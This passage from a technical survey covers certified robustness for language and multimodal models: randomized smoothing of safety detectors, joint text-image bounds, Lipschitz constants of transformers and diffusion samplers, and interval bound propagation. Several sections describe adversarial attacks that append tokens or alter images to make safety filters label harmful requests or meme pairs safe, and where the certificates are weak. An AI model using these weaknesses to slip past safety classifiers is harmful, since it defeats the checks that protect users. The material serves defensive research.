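Chen and colleagues apply this to safety detectors, which are language models instructed to answer only whether a request is safe or unsafe. Their program adds noise to a harmful request, has a second model (a purifier) reconstruct the text, and passes the result to the detector. They tested 50 harmful requests with a million noisy copies of each. They also consider certifying generated replies through an oracle, but expect useful guarantees to be hard to obtain that way.

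With b = 0.1 and uniform noise, a detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 replaced tokens, and one built on the smaller Llama-3-8B had a radius of 1.54. A much larger radius would not make sense, because Chen and colleagues judged that a request could lose only 2.12 key tokens on average and still be harmful.

With masking and GPT-4o as the purifier, the Llama detector exceeded even that, with an average radius of 2.76, because GPT-4o could reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context after the harmful words were removed. The certificate is valid, but part of its radius covers requests that are no longer harmful.

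In a second setting, the Llama-3-8B detector reached a radius of 6.41 tokens with b = 0.25. The program appends 20 padding strings to the request and adds noise to everything after the tenth token. The attacker may not change the first ten tokens. The radius counts replacements inside the noised region, so it does not measure how long a hostile suffix the detector can withstand. At b = 1 the radius becomes infinite, because the detector then gets no information from beyond the first ten tokens. Chen and colleagues call such a result misleading, because a few words at the end of a request can change its meaning.

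All of these certificates depend on an unusually low threshold, guaranteeing only that the probability of the answer "unsafe" stays above 0.000046. Under masking with b = 0.1, even a detector that flags every noisy copy of the original request is guaranteed to flag only 10% of copies after one replacement and 1% after two. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1, the average radius fell to zero for both kinds of noise.

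### Insertions, deletions and small moves

Masking covers only replacements. Deleting random tokens without leaving a blank also covers insertions and deletions, because texts of different lengths can be reduced to the same text. If the program deletes each token with a fixed probability q, then with probability at least q^d all the edited tokens are deleted, in which case the remaining text has the same distribution for both versions. The total variation distance is therefore at most 1 − q^d, which is the same bound as for masking but holds for any mix of d insertions, deletions and replacements.

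*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate for longer texts, so that roughly the same number of tokens remains at any length. If about 50 remain, the rate is 0.9 for a 500-token article and 0.99 for a 5,000-token report. Replacing five tokens can then shift the output by at most 0.41 for the article and 0.05 for the report.

Insertions complicate the proof because a longer text gets a higher deletion rate. Huang and colleagues go through every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements within the budget and solve a knapsack problem for each. On four text-classification tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, their average certified radius was more than 50% larger than that of earlier methods, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Those tasks suit the method because an angry review is still recognisable from 50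 scattered words, but the method usually deletes a detail that appears only once, such as a dose in a leaflet.

Counting changed tokens also treats every replacement as equally serious. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) keeps a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Its certificate accounts for both how many tokens the attacker changes and how far their embeddings move.

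A simplified version shows what this can gain. Suppose the program hides half the tokens and adds noise of size σ to the embeddings of the rest. The attacker replaces one token with another whose embedding lies a distance σ away. Half the time the token is hidden, and otherwise the Gaussian bound of 0.38 applies, so the total variation distance is 0.19, compared with 0.50 from hiding tokens alone. However, the guarantee now covers only replacements within the distance limit. Even those can be harmful, as the trouble that embeddings have with reversed instructions suggests.

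### Changing the text and the image at once

A certificate for changes to the photograph holds only if the question is unchanged, and vice versa, so neither covers an attack that changes both.

Suppose the program hides half the tokens, the attacker replaces one word, and the change to the photograph is as large as σ. The system recommends an overdose only if the attacker's word is not hidden and the photograph, after noise is added, has shifted more than 0.5σ in the direction of the attacker's change. Altering the photograph alone never produces an overdose. Altering the word alone does so 15% of the time, and altering both does so 35% of the time. If the acceptable limit is 20%, the system passes when either input is altered alone but fails when both are.

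Delattre and colleagues solve the joint problem exactly for their text-and-image safety filter. Let p be the probability that the filter labels the original noisy pair "unsafe". As in the Gaussian proof, r is ε/σ and t is the image noise along the attacker's change. Their theorem gives the lowest probability after the attack:

1. The two kinds of noise are independent, so the probability ratio of a noisy pair is the text's ratio g multiplied by the image's ratio, exp(r·t − r²/2).
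2. The worst filter labels a pair "unsafe" only if this product is below some threshold T. For a noisy text with ratio g, that means images with t below (ln T − ln g)/r + r/2.
3. The threshold must spend exactly p: Σ before(text) · Φ((ln T − ln g)/r + r/2) = p. The left side rises smoothly with T, so exactly one T works.
4. After the attack, t is larger by r on average. The lowest possible probability is therefore Σ after(text) · Φ((ln T − ln g)/r − r/2).
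5. This value falls as the image change grows, so the largest permitted change is the worst. One then takes the minimum over all permitted texts, and for uniform noise or masking only the number of changed tokens matters.

The image noise makes the problem easier in one respect, because it smooths out the jumps in the text's ratios, so no item has to be split to fit the knapsack.

For masking, the answer simplifies to

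b^d · Φ(Φ⁻¹((p − 1 + b^d)/b^d) − ε/σ)

The factor b^d is the probability that the noise hides every changed token. The fraction inside is the smallest share of those cases that the filter could have labelled "unsafe" before the attack, and the Gaussian bound then applies to that share. If p is below 1 − b^d, the bound guarantees nothing.

Applying the two single-input bounds in turn is also valid, because each holds from any starting point, but it can give a much weaker guarantee than the joint formula. With b = 0.25, three replaced tokens, ε = 2σ and p = 0.9995, the joint formula guarantees 0.0069. Bounding the image change first and the text change second guarantees nothing, and the opposite order guarantees 0.000015.

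### Pairs that are harmful only together

Delattre and colleagues built a test set of 400 image-text pairs from Hateful Memes, a public research collection. LLaVA-Guard, an openly available safety classifier, rated every image and every caption, such as "Look how many people love you", safe on its own but rated every pair unsafe. The attacker tries to get a pair labelled safe by altering the image and appending tokens to the caption. The program adds uniform noise with b = 0.25 to the appended region only. It also adds Gaussian noise to the image and then denoises it.

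| Method | Average image radius (ℓ₂) | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Noise on the text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Noise on both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

Joint protection seems to weaken the guarantees only slightly, but the averages cover only 100 pairs for which at least one method certified something. The figure of 3.76 also applies with just one appended token, so the two numbers in the last row do not form a single guarantee. With σ = 0.5, the method certified 38% of pairs against an image change of 0.5 combined with three tokens. With five or more tokens, it certified almost nothing. Part of that limit comes from sampling. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies are classified as "unsafe", the masking formula, which is nearly exact here, allows at most five tokens.

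The results are much worse when the attacker may replace words in the caption itself, with the average text budget dropping to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. Changing "love" to "hate" in the caption above can flip the label. Adding noise throughout the caption also makes the smoothed filter miss more harmful pairs. At b = 0.25, with no image noise, it recognised 32% of them, compared with 95% when the noise affected only the appended region.

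Delattre and colleagues also compared their hybrid method with an earlier one, MMCert, which shows the model a random subset of the tokens and image patches. When their version of MMCert kept half of each, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 1.00 to 0.12, and it certified none of 100 pairs. The drop is plausible, since a pair stops being harmful once either the crucial word or the crucial part of the image is missing. But the count of zero is not a fair comparison, because the threshold for MMCert must have been higher than the hybrid method's threshold of 0.000046. If all 100 probabilities had been below 0.000046, their average could not have been 0.12.

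### A threshold of 0.000046 and false alarms

Delattre and colleagues took this threshold from Chen and colleagues, and it accounts for most of the certified image radius. With σ = 1, it adds 3.91 to the radius that a majority vote would give, so a pair that the filter labels "unsafe" in exactly half of its noisy copies has a radius of 3.91 instead of 0. The effect is even greater for text, where a majority vote with b = 0.25 could not certify a single changed token.

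A filter at the threshold labels a harmful pair "unsafe" about once in 22,000 noisy copies. If the filter checks only one noisy copy, as a fast system would, the certificate guarantees almost no protection. To catch an attacked pair 99% of the time, the system has to draw 100,000 copies and flag the pair if even one is labeled "unsafe".

The same rule applies to harmless inputs, so if the filter wrongly flags one noisy copy in 100,000, a harmless input sets off the alarm 63% of the time. To keep false alarms below 1%, the filter must wrongly flag no more than about one copy in ten million.

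Noise alone can cause such errors. For example, with b = 0.1, the masking kernel hides "log" in a tenth of the copies of the harmless request "how to log into a corporate network". If the purifier fills that blank with "hack" once in 2,000 times, and the detector flags the result, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.00005, which is already above the threshold.

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless chat prompts. If the detector flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt, its false-alarm rate on that prompt is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. They warn that this is not an independent estimate, because they used the same prompts to set the threshold, and that it does not establish a false-alarm rate for harmless requests in general. It provides even less evidence about LLaVA-Guard, a different detector that judges images as well as text.

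### A joint bound for free-form replies

A bound on the whole output distribution needs no threshold and no filter. Suppose the program adds independent noise to the question and the photograph. We can draw the noisy questions before and after the attack jointly, so that they are identical with probability 1 − TV_text. We can do the same for the photographs, which are then identical with probability 1 − TV_image. Both match with a probability equal to the product, and in that case the model receives the same input and can give the same reply. Therefore

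TV of the replies ≤ 1 − (1 − TV_text)(1 − TV_image)

With b = 0.9 and one replaced token, the text term is 0.10. For an image change of ε = σ, the image term is 0.38. The joint bound is 1 − 0.90 × 0.62 ≈ 0.44, slightly lower than the 0.48 from adding the two terms. When masking is combined with Gaussian noise, the joint bound equals the distance between the two distributions of noisy inputs, so no better bound is possible without knowing more about the model.

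The guarantee is much weaker for rare harms. Applying the hybrid formula to the opposite event shows that an overdose rate of 1 in 10,000 can rise to about 1,030 in 10,000, compared with 33 in 10,000 when the attacker can change only the photograph. Nearly all of the increase comes from the one case in ten in which the model sees the attacker's word.

A developer can reduce this loss of information if the attacker cannot change the question. The program can then leave the parent's words intact and add noise only to the photograph and to text from elsewhere, such as a leaflet found online. The bound still holds, with d now counting changes to the leaflet. The model always receives "six-year-old", but at b = 0.9 it still misses nine in ten of the leaflet's words, possibly including the dose.

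## Can a Lipschitz constant limit the shift?

Noise protects the output by hiding details of the input, including some the parent needs, such as the dose on the label. A generator whose output changes only gradually with its input would not need the noise. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs, would limit how far the output could move for a given change in the input.

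### Using the same seed twice

Write the generator as a function G(y, z), where y is the input and z is the random seed, meaning all the random numbers the program draws while producing one output. Suppose that, for every seed, changing the input by a distance ε moves the output by at most L·ε. Then

W₁(outputs for y, outputs for y′) ≤ L · ‖y − y′‖

W₁ is the average distance between paired outputs, under the pairing of the two distributions that makes this average smallest. The proof pairs the outputs that the two inputs produce from the same seed. The outputs in each pair are at most L·‖y − y′‖ apart, so their average distance is also at most L·‖y − y′‖, and W₁ can't be larger than that average. Only the proof uses matching seeds, so the real program can draw a fresh one for every request.

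For example, suppose a program calculates a dose in millilitres for a child who weighs y kilograms, using G(y, z) = 0.25·y·(1 + 0.2z), where the seed z is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For a child of 20 kg, the dose is between 4 and 6 ml. Each extra kilogram adds between 0.20 and 0.30 ml, depending on z, so L is 0.30. If someone changes the recorded weight to 21 kg, W₁ is at most 0.30 ml, and its true value is the average increase, 0.25 ml.

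This small shift still raises the probability of a dose above 6 ml from 0 to 14%, because many doses were just below 6 ml. Besides bounding W₁, the proof shows that no single dose moves by more than 0.30 ml, so a dose above 6.3 ml remains impossible. In general, the probability of a harmful output after the change is at most the probability, before the change, of an output within L·ε of a harmful one. Unlike a bound on W₁ alone, this can protect against rare harms, provided that the model's usual outputs are not close to harmful ones.

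Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, prove the W₁ bound for inputs up to a given size. A Gaussian seed has no maximum size, so a single L may not hold for every seed. They show that the bound still holds in this case, with an arbitrarily small constant added, if for any given size some L holds for all seeds below it.

### When there is a correct distribution

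Altekrüger and colleagues study inverse problems, such as reconstructing a picture of the body from a scanner's noisy measurements. Many pictures could have produced the same measurements. Bayes' theorem gives each picture a probability, and these probabilities form the posterior, the distribution the generator should reproduce.

The posterior is stable under conditions on the measurement noise that typically hold for Gaussian noise. The W₁ distance between the posteriors for two measurements is then at most a constant C times the distance between the measurements. The most probable picture is not stable in this way. In one example, the posterior has two peaks, and the most probable value jumps from one to the other as the measurement passes zero.

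C can be large when the measurement is precise. Suppose the hidden value is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the scanner adds Gaussian noise of size σ. Bayes' theorem then gives C = 1/σ², which is 1 for σ = 1 and 100 for σ = 0.1. A generator that reproduces these posteriors exactly cannot have a smaller constant.

### From a small average error to a single patient

Training reduces a generator's average error over many measurements, but a patient cares about the error for their own measurement. Altekrüger and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that if the average W₁ error is E and a measurement consists of n numbers, the error at one particular measurement is at most a constant times E^(1/(n+1)).

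For n = 2, an average error of 0.001 makes this factor 0.1. For n = 100, the same average error makes it 0.93. Reducing it to 0.1 would require an average error of 10⁻¹⁰¹. The photograph of the medicine bottle has n = 150,528.

The exponent comes from balancing two error terms. Any ball of radius r around the patient's measurement contains a neighbour whose error is at most about E/rⁿ, since otherwise the average error would exceed E. Moving from that neighbour back to the patient adds at most (L + C)·r, because the generator and the posterior both change gradually. Shrinking the ball increases the first term but reduces the second, and the best radius is proportional to E^(1/(n+1)).

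These assumptions do not allow a better exponent. A generator could be perfect except near one measurement, where it shifts every output by up to h, with the shift decreasing at a fixed rate away from that measurement. The affected region has a volume proportional to hⁿ, so the shift adds only about h^(n+1) to the average error.

The guarantee is weaker for unlikely measurements because the ball around them contains less probability, so errors there barely affect the average. In the version of the theorem that holds for any E up to 1, one term grows as 1/p^(n+1), where p is the probability density at the measurement. For n = 2, dividing the density by 10 multiplies that term by 1,000, and an attacker can look for such low-density measurements.

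Altekrüger and colleagues also apply the theorem to attacks. They consider the distance between the generator's output distribution for the attacked measurement and the correct posterior for the original one. As the training error goes to zero, this distance is at most C times the size of the attack, so the attack can move the output no further than a real change in the measurement would justify. But the theorem assumes that the generator's constant L is known, and L is hard to obtain for large models.

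### Constants of ordinary networks

The simplest way to bound a network's constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. Twelve layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 2¹² = 4,096, so a change of 0.5 in the input could move the output by up to 2,048. A constant of 2 is easy to reach in transformers, the networks behind most language models, because their residual connections add a block's input to its output. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that this can double the constant at every layer even if each block has a constant of only 1.

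Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants an overly pessimistic estimate. Multiplying them assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Finding a network's exact constant is NP-hard.

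For transformers, the product may not be finite. In an attention layer, each token is a list of numbers, and its dot products with the other tokens serve as scores. The layer turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 and outputs a weighted average of the tokens. Both sides of each dot product come from the input, so a small change in one token alters its scores more when the other tokens are larger. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that such a layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

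A small example shows why. Suppose three tokens are the numbers 0, s and −s, and each score is the product of two tokens. If the first token moves slightly away from 0, its output moves (1 + 2s²)/3 times as far, which is 67 times for s = 10 and 6,667 times for s = 100.

Real transformers rescale their tokens before attention, which keeps them within some radius R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derive a finite bound for this case. For the type of attention that text generators use, where each token can look only at earlier ones, and a sequence of n tokens, it is

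√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a list of numbers when computing the scores, and ‖V‖ is the largest factor when computing the average. Measurements by Castin and colleagues on two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, imply that ‖A‖R² is at least in the hundreds. With ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and 100 tokens, the bound is about 1,740 for one layer. Multiplying the bounds for twelve such layers gives about 10³⁹.

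Castin and colleagues constructed inputs that produce the worst-case √n growth. On ordinary text, the sensitivity of BERT's attention layers grew more slowly, at about n^(1/4). At that rate, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would make a layer about three times as sensitive, compared with ten times under √n growth.

The rescaling step can also amplify a change enormously, because it usually divides a token by the spread of its numbers, which may be close to zero. *BlockCert* (2025), a method for certifying parts of transformers, could establish limits for some layers of the small model TinyLlama, but only near particular inputs. For whole transformers, it assumes the Lipschitz constant is limited.

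### Transformers trained with a limit

Another option is to design the network so that its constant stays small. Newhouse and colleagues made four main changes to a transformer:

1. After every training step, they limit how much each weight matrix can stretch its input.
2. Each of the N residual connections outputs a mixture, (N − 1)/N of the old value and 1/N of the block's output, instead of their sum.
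3. Attention divides its scores by the number of dimensions, d, instead of the usual √d.
4. They remove the rescaling step and shrink the activation function so that it never stretches a change.

On a small collection of Shakespeare's text, this worked well. A model with a constant below 2 predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time and reached a lower prediction error than a standard baseline, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. On internet text, with 145 million parameters, the cost was much higher:

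| Model | Bound on the constant | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | none | 39.4% |
| Tightest weight limit | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser weight limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer, an earlier design | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Loosest weight limit, four times as much training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is probably very loose. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard one. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. This is encouraging for reliability, but it doesn't rule out an attack that shifts the output much more.

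Even the constant of 10 guarantees little about the next token, because it applies to root-mean-square changes, which average over many numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a root-mean-square change of 0.1 in the scores means one token's score can rise by 22 while the others stay the same, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million token almost certain.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, design an attention layer that acts like a step downhill on a bowl-shaped surface. If the step is short enough, it never moves two points further apart. Their transformer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for changes to the token it is processing, however many other tokens there are. For changes to those other tokens, they prove only that a finite constant exists, and it depends on the network's depth. An attacker who alters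 a photograph or a leaflet changes mostly these other tokens.

Image classifiers without attention have done better. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained classifiers with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. They replaced attention with a step that shifts parts of the image's representation sideways, which cannot increase distances. On ImageNet, their models improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models for changes of size 1. A similar network could serve as the image encoder of a multimodal assistant, but the decoder that generates the reply would still need its own bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

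A small constant must also be computed correctly. Brau and colleagues describe a common shortcut that approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Researchers who checked one widely used certifier found similar flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a network on 98.42% of test images even though attacks within the certified distance succeeded.

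### Noise as a source of Lipschitz constants

Randomized smoothing also produces a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that, for any base model, if p is the smoothed probability of an event, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit change of the input. This Lipschitz bound is another form of the event bound.

Gaussian noise provides a baseline for judging other methods. If the two most different replies are at distance 1, noise with σ = 0.5 guarantees that W₁ changes by at most 0.80 per unit of ε. A network's own Lipschitz constant must be below 0.80 to improve on that, and the bounds for ordinary transformers are far higher.

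For generated images compared by pixel distance, however, a Lipschitz constant can limit the shift much more tightly than smoothing. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels can be up to 388 apart in ℓ₂ distance, so smoothing at ε = σ = 0.5 limits W₁ only to about 149. An image generator with a Lipschitz constant of 2 would limit it to 1, without hiding anything in the input.

### How a changed prompt affects a diffusion sampler

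At each step of a diffusion model, a network can compute how fast and in which direction to change the unfinished picture x. This velocity depends on x, the time t and a condition c, such as an encoded prompt. Suppose we run the model twice from the same starting noise, with conditions a distance δ apart.

The gap g between the two unfinished pictures grows for two reasons. The different conditions lead to different velocities, which widens the gap by up to L_c·δ per unit of time, where L_c is the network's Lipschitz constant for the condition. The gap also feeds on itself, because different unfinished pictures get different velocities. This adds up to L·g, where L is the constant for x. Together,

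rate of growth of g ≤ L·g + L_c·δ

and Grönwall's inequality, a standard result on such growth, gives a final gap of at most L_c·δ·(e^(LT) − 1)/L after a running time T. *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* (2026) proves a general version, with an L that varies over time, for a model that predicts physical quantities such as pressure. It bounds W₂, a relative of W₁ that squares the distances before averaging and is never smaller than W₁. *RelaxFlow* (2026), which generates 3D objects from text, has a bound with a similar exponential factor.

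With δ = 0.1, L_c = 1 and T = 1, the limit on the final gap grows quickly:

| Constant L for the unfinished picture | Final gap at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 220 |
| 20 | 2.4 million |

The exponential factor can be much too pessimistic, because the Lipschitz constant can be the same whether the velocities push paths apart or pull them together. If they always pull nearby paths together at a rate of 10, the gap in this example never exceeds 0.01. The Lipschitz constant may still be 10, in which case the general bound is about 22,000 times as large.

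In an extreme case, the model should produce one fixed picture for each condition. If training mixes in noise at a constant rate, the ideal velocity has a Lipschitz constant of 1/t, where t falls to zero as the picture becomes clear. The exponential factor is then infinite, even though all paths for a given condition end at the same picture.

Better proofs could use this pull, but it cannot hold everywhere. A model that can draw either a green tick or a red cross from the same prompt must separate some nearby paths.

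### Choosing a token

The same-seed argument fails for text because token selection is discontinuous. A program typically draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gives each token a share of that range equal to its probability. If "5" has the range from 0 to 0.60 and "50" has the rest, a seed that draws 0.599 gives "5". If a faint change to the photograph moves the border to 0.598, the same seed gives "50". For that seed, an arbitrarily small change in the input can change the output completely, so no finite L exists.

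Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, where only the scores behind a label can have a Lipschitz constant. For a language model, one can bound the change in the logits, the scores that the softmax function converts into token probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that this conversion at least halves any change, as long as one measures both logits and probabilities with the same kind of distance. So if no logit changes by more than η, no token's probability can change by more than η/2.

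The same condition also limits the whole distribution. The largest shift occurs when some logits rise by η and all the others fall by η, which multiplies the odds between the two groups by e^(2η). It follows that the total variation distance is at most tanh(η/2), and the max-divergence is at most 2η:

| Largest change in any logit, η | TV at most | A token's probability can grow at most |
|---|---|---|
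| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 0.46 | 7.4 times |
| 5 | 0.99 | 22,000 times |

This bound protects against rare tokens better than Gaussian noise can, since noise leaves the max-divergence infinite. It requires the decoder to sample from all tokens, including unlikely ones. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model favour likely tokens more strongly, weakens the bound because the logits are divided by a smaller number. At a temperature of 0.5, η doubles, and under greedy decoding the guarantee disappears. The bound also covers only one token, and the shifts can accumulate over a long reply.

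Each word replacement moves a token's embedding by at least some minimum distance, so an attacker who edits words cannot make the change arbitrarily small. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier whose Lipschitz constant limits how much its scores can change per edit, so one run gives a certified radius in edits.

### Small constants and sharp distinctions

Altekrüger and colleagues note that a generator with a small Lipschitz constant can express less. Dividing a language model's logits by a large number always reduces their constant, but it also makes the model less decisive. If "5" and "50" are the only options and the logit for "5" is 10 higher, "5" has a probability of 99.995%. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces this to 73%.

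In principle, a small Lipschitz constant excludes only functions that have to change faster than it allows. Brau and colleagues report that suitably designed networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant, at least when the output is a single number, although some simple networks with limited weights cannot. Furuya and colleagues prove a similar approximation result for their transformer.

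Two labels that read "5 ml" and "50 ml" differ only in the final zero. If that zero covers 12 pixels and is black on white, photographs of the two labels are 6 apart in ℓ₂ distance. To give the correct dose a probability of 99.99% on each, a model must change the difference between the two doses' logits by 18.4 over that distance, or 3.1 per unit. If the difference never changes faster than that, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can multiply the odds of the wrong dose by at most 4.6, raising its probability from 1 in 10,000 to less than 5 in 10,000. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 allows it to reach 33 in 10,000. A model could therefore tell these labels apart with high confidence and still have a useful guarantee, if someone could train it and prove a bound close to 3.1.

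If the zero is printed so faintly that each colour value differs by only 0.1, the two photographs are 0.6 apart. The difference between the logits then has to change ten times as fast, so the guarantee at ε = 0.5 is vacuous. No other method could do much better here, because a change of 0.5 takes the photograph most of the way from one label to the other.

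## Can interval methods bound what a generator produces?

A Lipschitz constant for a whole network must hold for every possible input, so one steep region makes it large. Interval methods avoid this by examining only the permitted versions of one photograph. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each number from layer to layer.

### Two neurons by hand

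Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output. The inputs are the brightness values of two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network computes

h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₁ − 2x₂, y = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂)

where ReLU, a common building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

It is convenient to describe each interval by its centre c and its radius r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

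new centre = W·c + b, new radius = |W|·r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The signs don't matter for the radius because the attacker can push each input in whichever direction does more damage.

The interval for h₁ has centre 0.8 and radius 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The interval for h₂ has centre −0.2 and the same radius, so h₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.1. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so we can apply it to the endpoints of each interval. This leaves the first interval unchanged and turns the second into 0 to 0.1. The output y is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and at most 1.1 − 0 = 1.1.

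These limits are valid but loose, since y only ranges from 0.5 to 1.05. The lower limit of 0.4 combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but no single input gives both, because h₁ is lowest when the first pixel is dark and the second is bright, and h₂ is highest when the first is bright and the second is dark. The method misses this because it treats the two neurons as independent, even though they depend on the same pixels.

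Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are wider than the true range. For example, if y = x − x and x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts y between −2 and 2, although y is always 0.

The error in interval bounds can grow exponentially with depth. A layer that rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees leaves all distances unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But the interval rule multiplies the radius by √2 at each such layer, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

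### Keeping track of shared inputs

Linear relaxations reduce this error by recording how each quantity depends on earlier ones. One kind uses zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as sequences of linear expressions with shared unknowns. If x is written as 1·e, with e between −1 and 1, then x − x is 1·e − 1·e = 0, as it should be. Another kind bounds each neuron from below and above by linear functions of earlier neurons. ReLU isn't linear, so the method encloses it between two lines. For h₂ between −0.5 and 0.1, ReLU(h₂) is at least h₂/2 and at most (h₂ + 0.5)/6. Substituting these lines gives

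(11x₁ − 4x₂ − 0.5)/6 ≤ y ≤ 1.5x₁

and the permitted pixel values then put y between 0.5 and 1.05, which is exact.

Larger networks usually leave a gap, because every enclosure includes some values the network cannot produce. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues describe how this leads to spurious counterexamples in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). These violate the desired property in the relaxed network but not in the real one. The researchers tighten the enclosure around each spurious counterexample and try again. Many verifiers instead split the problem into cases, such as h₂ above and below zero, and solve each separately, though 50 undecided neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ cases.

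Linear relaxations also need far more memory. Interval propagation stores two numbers per neuron, whereas a single linear bound in terms of the pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph can need 150,528 coefficients. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) compared implementations of DeepPoly, a widely used linear relaxation. The largest network that any earlier implementation completed in their tests had about 968,000 neurons. Their own program, which exploits repeated patterns in the coefficients, completed one with 13.6 million. The resulting bounds may still be too loose to prove anything.

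### From logits to token probabilities

Suppose an interval method has shown that the logit of each token i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The token is most probable when its own logit is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. Its probability pᵢ therefore satisfies

e^(lᵢ) / (e^(lᵢ) + Σ e^(uⱼ)) ≤ pᵢ ≤ e^(uᵢ) / (e^(uᵢ) + Σ e^(lⱼ))

where the sums run over all the other tokens j. For the number in the reply "Give … ml", suppose there are three candidates:

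| Token | Original logit | Interval | Original probability | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 6 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 95.0% | 81.4% | 98.8% |
| "10" | 3 | 2 to 4 | 4.7% | 1.1% | 18.2% |
| "50" | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.24% | 0.11% | 0.48% |

The probability of the tenfold overdose can at most double, whereas the earlier bound for logits that move by up to 1 would let it grow by a factor of about seven. Repeating the calculation for every group of tokens bounds the total variation distance from the original distribution at 0.14.

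Separate intervals still lose information about how the logits change together. If a change to the photograph raised all three logits by 1, no probability would change, but three intervals of radius 1 would not rule out the overdose becoming seven times as likely. Linear relaxations can avoid this by bounding the differences between logits. With either method, the bound covers only one token.

### Generators with a random internal representation

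Some generators use randomness internally, not only when they choose tokens. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder turns a picture into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over a short list of numbers, called the latent variable. A decoder then turns a sample from this distribution into a picture.

Suppose the latent variable has k coordinates with a fixed variance s², and interval propagation shows that an attack moves the mean of each coordinate by at most r. Each coordinate adds at most r² to the squared distance between the old and new means, so the earlier KL formula for Gaussian noise gives

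KL ≤ k·r² / (2s²)

By the data-processing inequality, the same limit holds for the generated pictures, whatever the decoder does. Only the encoder needs interval analysis.

With 50 coordinates, s = 1 and r = 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 0.25. The event bound for Gaussian noise also applies, with √k·r/s = 0.71 in place of ε/σ, so the probability of a 1-in-10,000 event can rise to at most 13 in 10,000. At r = 0.5, the KL limit is 6.25 and the probability of the same event could rise to 43%. A smaller s also weakens the guarantee, but an encoder that has to preserve fine detail needs a small s. With s = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the KL limit is 25.

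As with PixelDP, the argument requires all information about the picture to pass through the noise, and it needs an extra term if the attack can also change the variance. Many multimodal assistants pass the encoder's output to the decoder without randomness, so a developer would have to add Gaussian noise to that output and could use intervals to work out how much.

### Certifying a likelihood score

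Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, applied interval propagation to a variational autoencoder, but for a different purpose. Such a model can score how typical a picture is of its training data, using a lower bound on the picture's log-probability under the model. The score rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes latent distributions far from a standard Gaussian. An attacker alters a real picture slightly to make its score drop sharply.

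To prevent this, Condessa and Kolter pass the whole ℓ∞ ball around a picture through the encoder, the random draw and the decoder. This gives a score that no permitted change can undercut, and they train the model to raise that guaranteed score instead of the ordinary one. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with 50 latent coordinates. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better:

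| Pixel change allowed for in training | MNIST: unaltered | MNIST: guaranteed | CIFAR-10: unaltered | CIFAR-10: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −28.4 | – | −76.1 | – |
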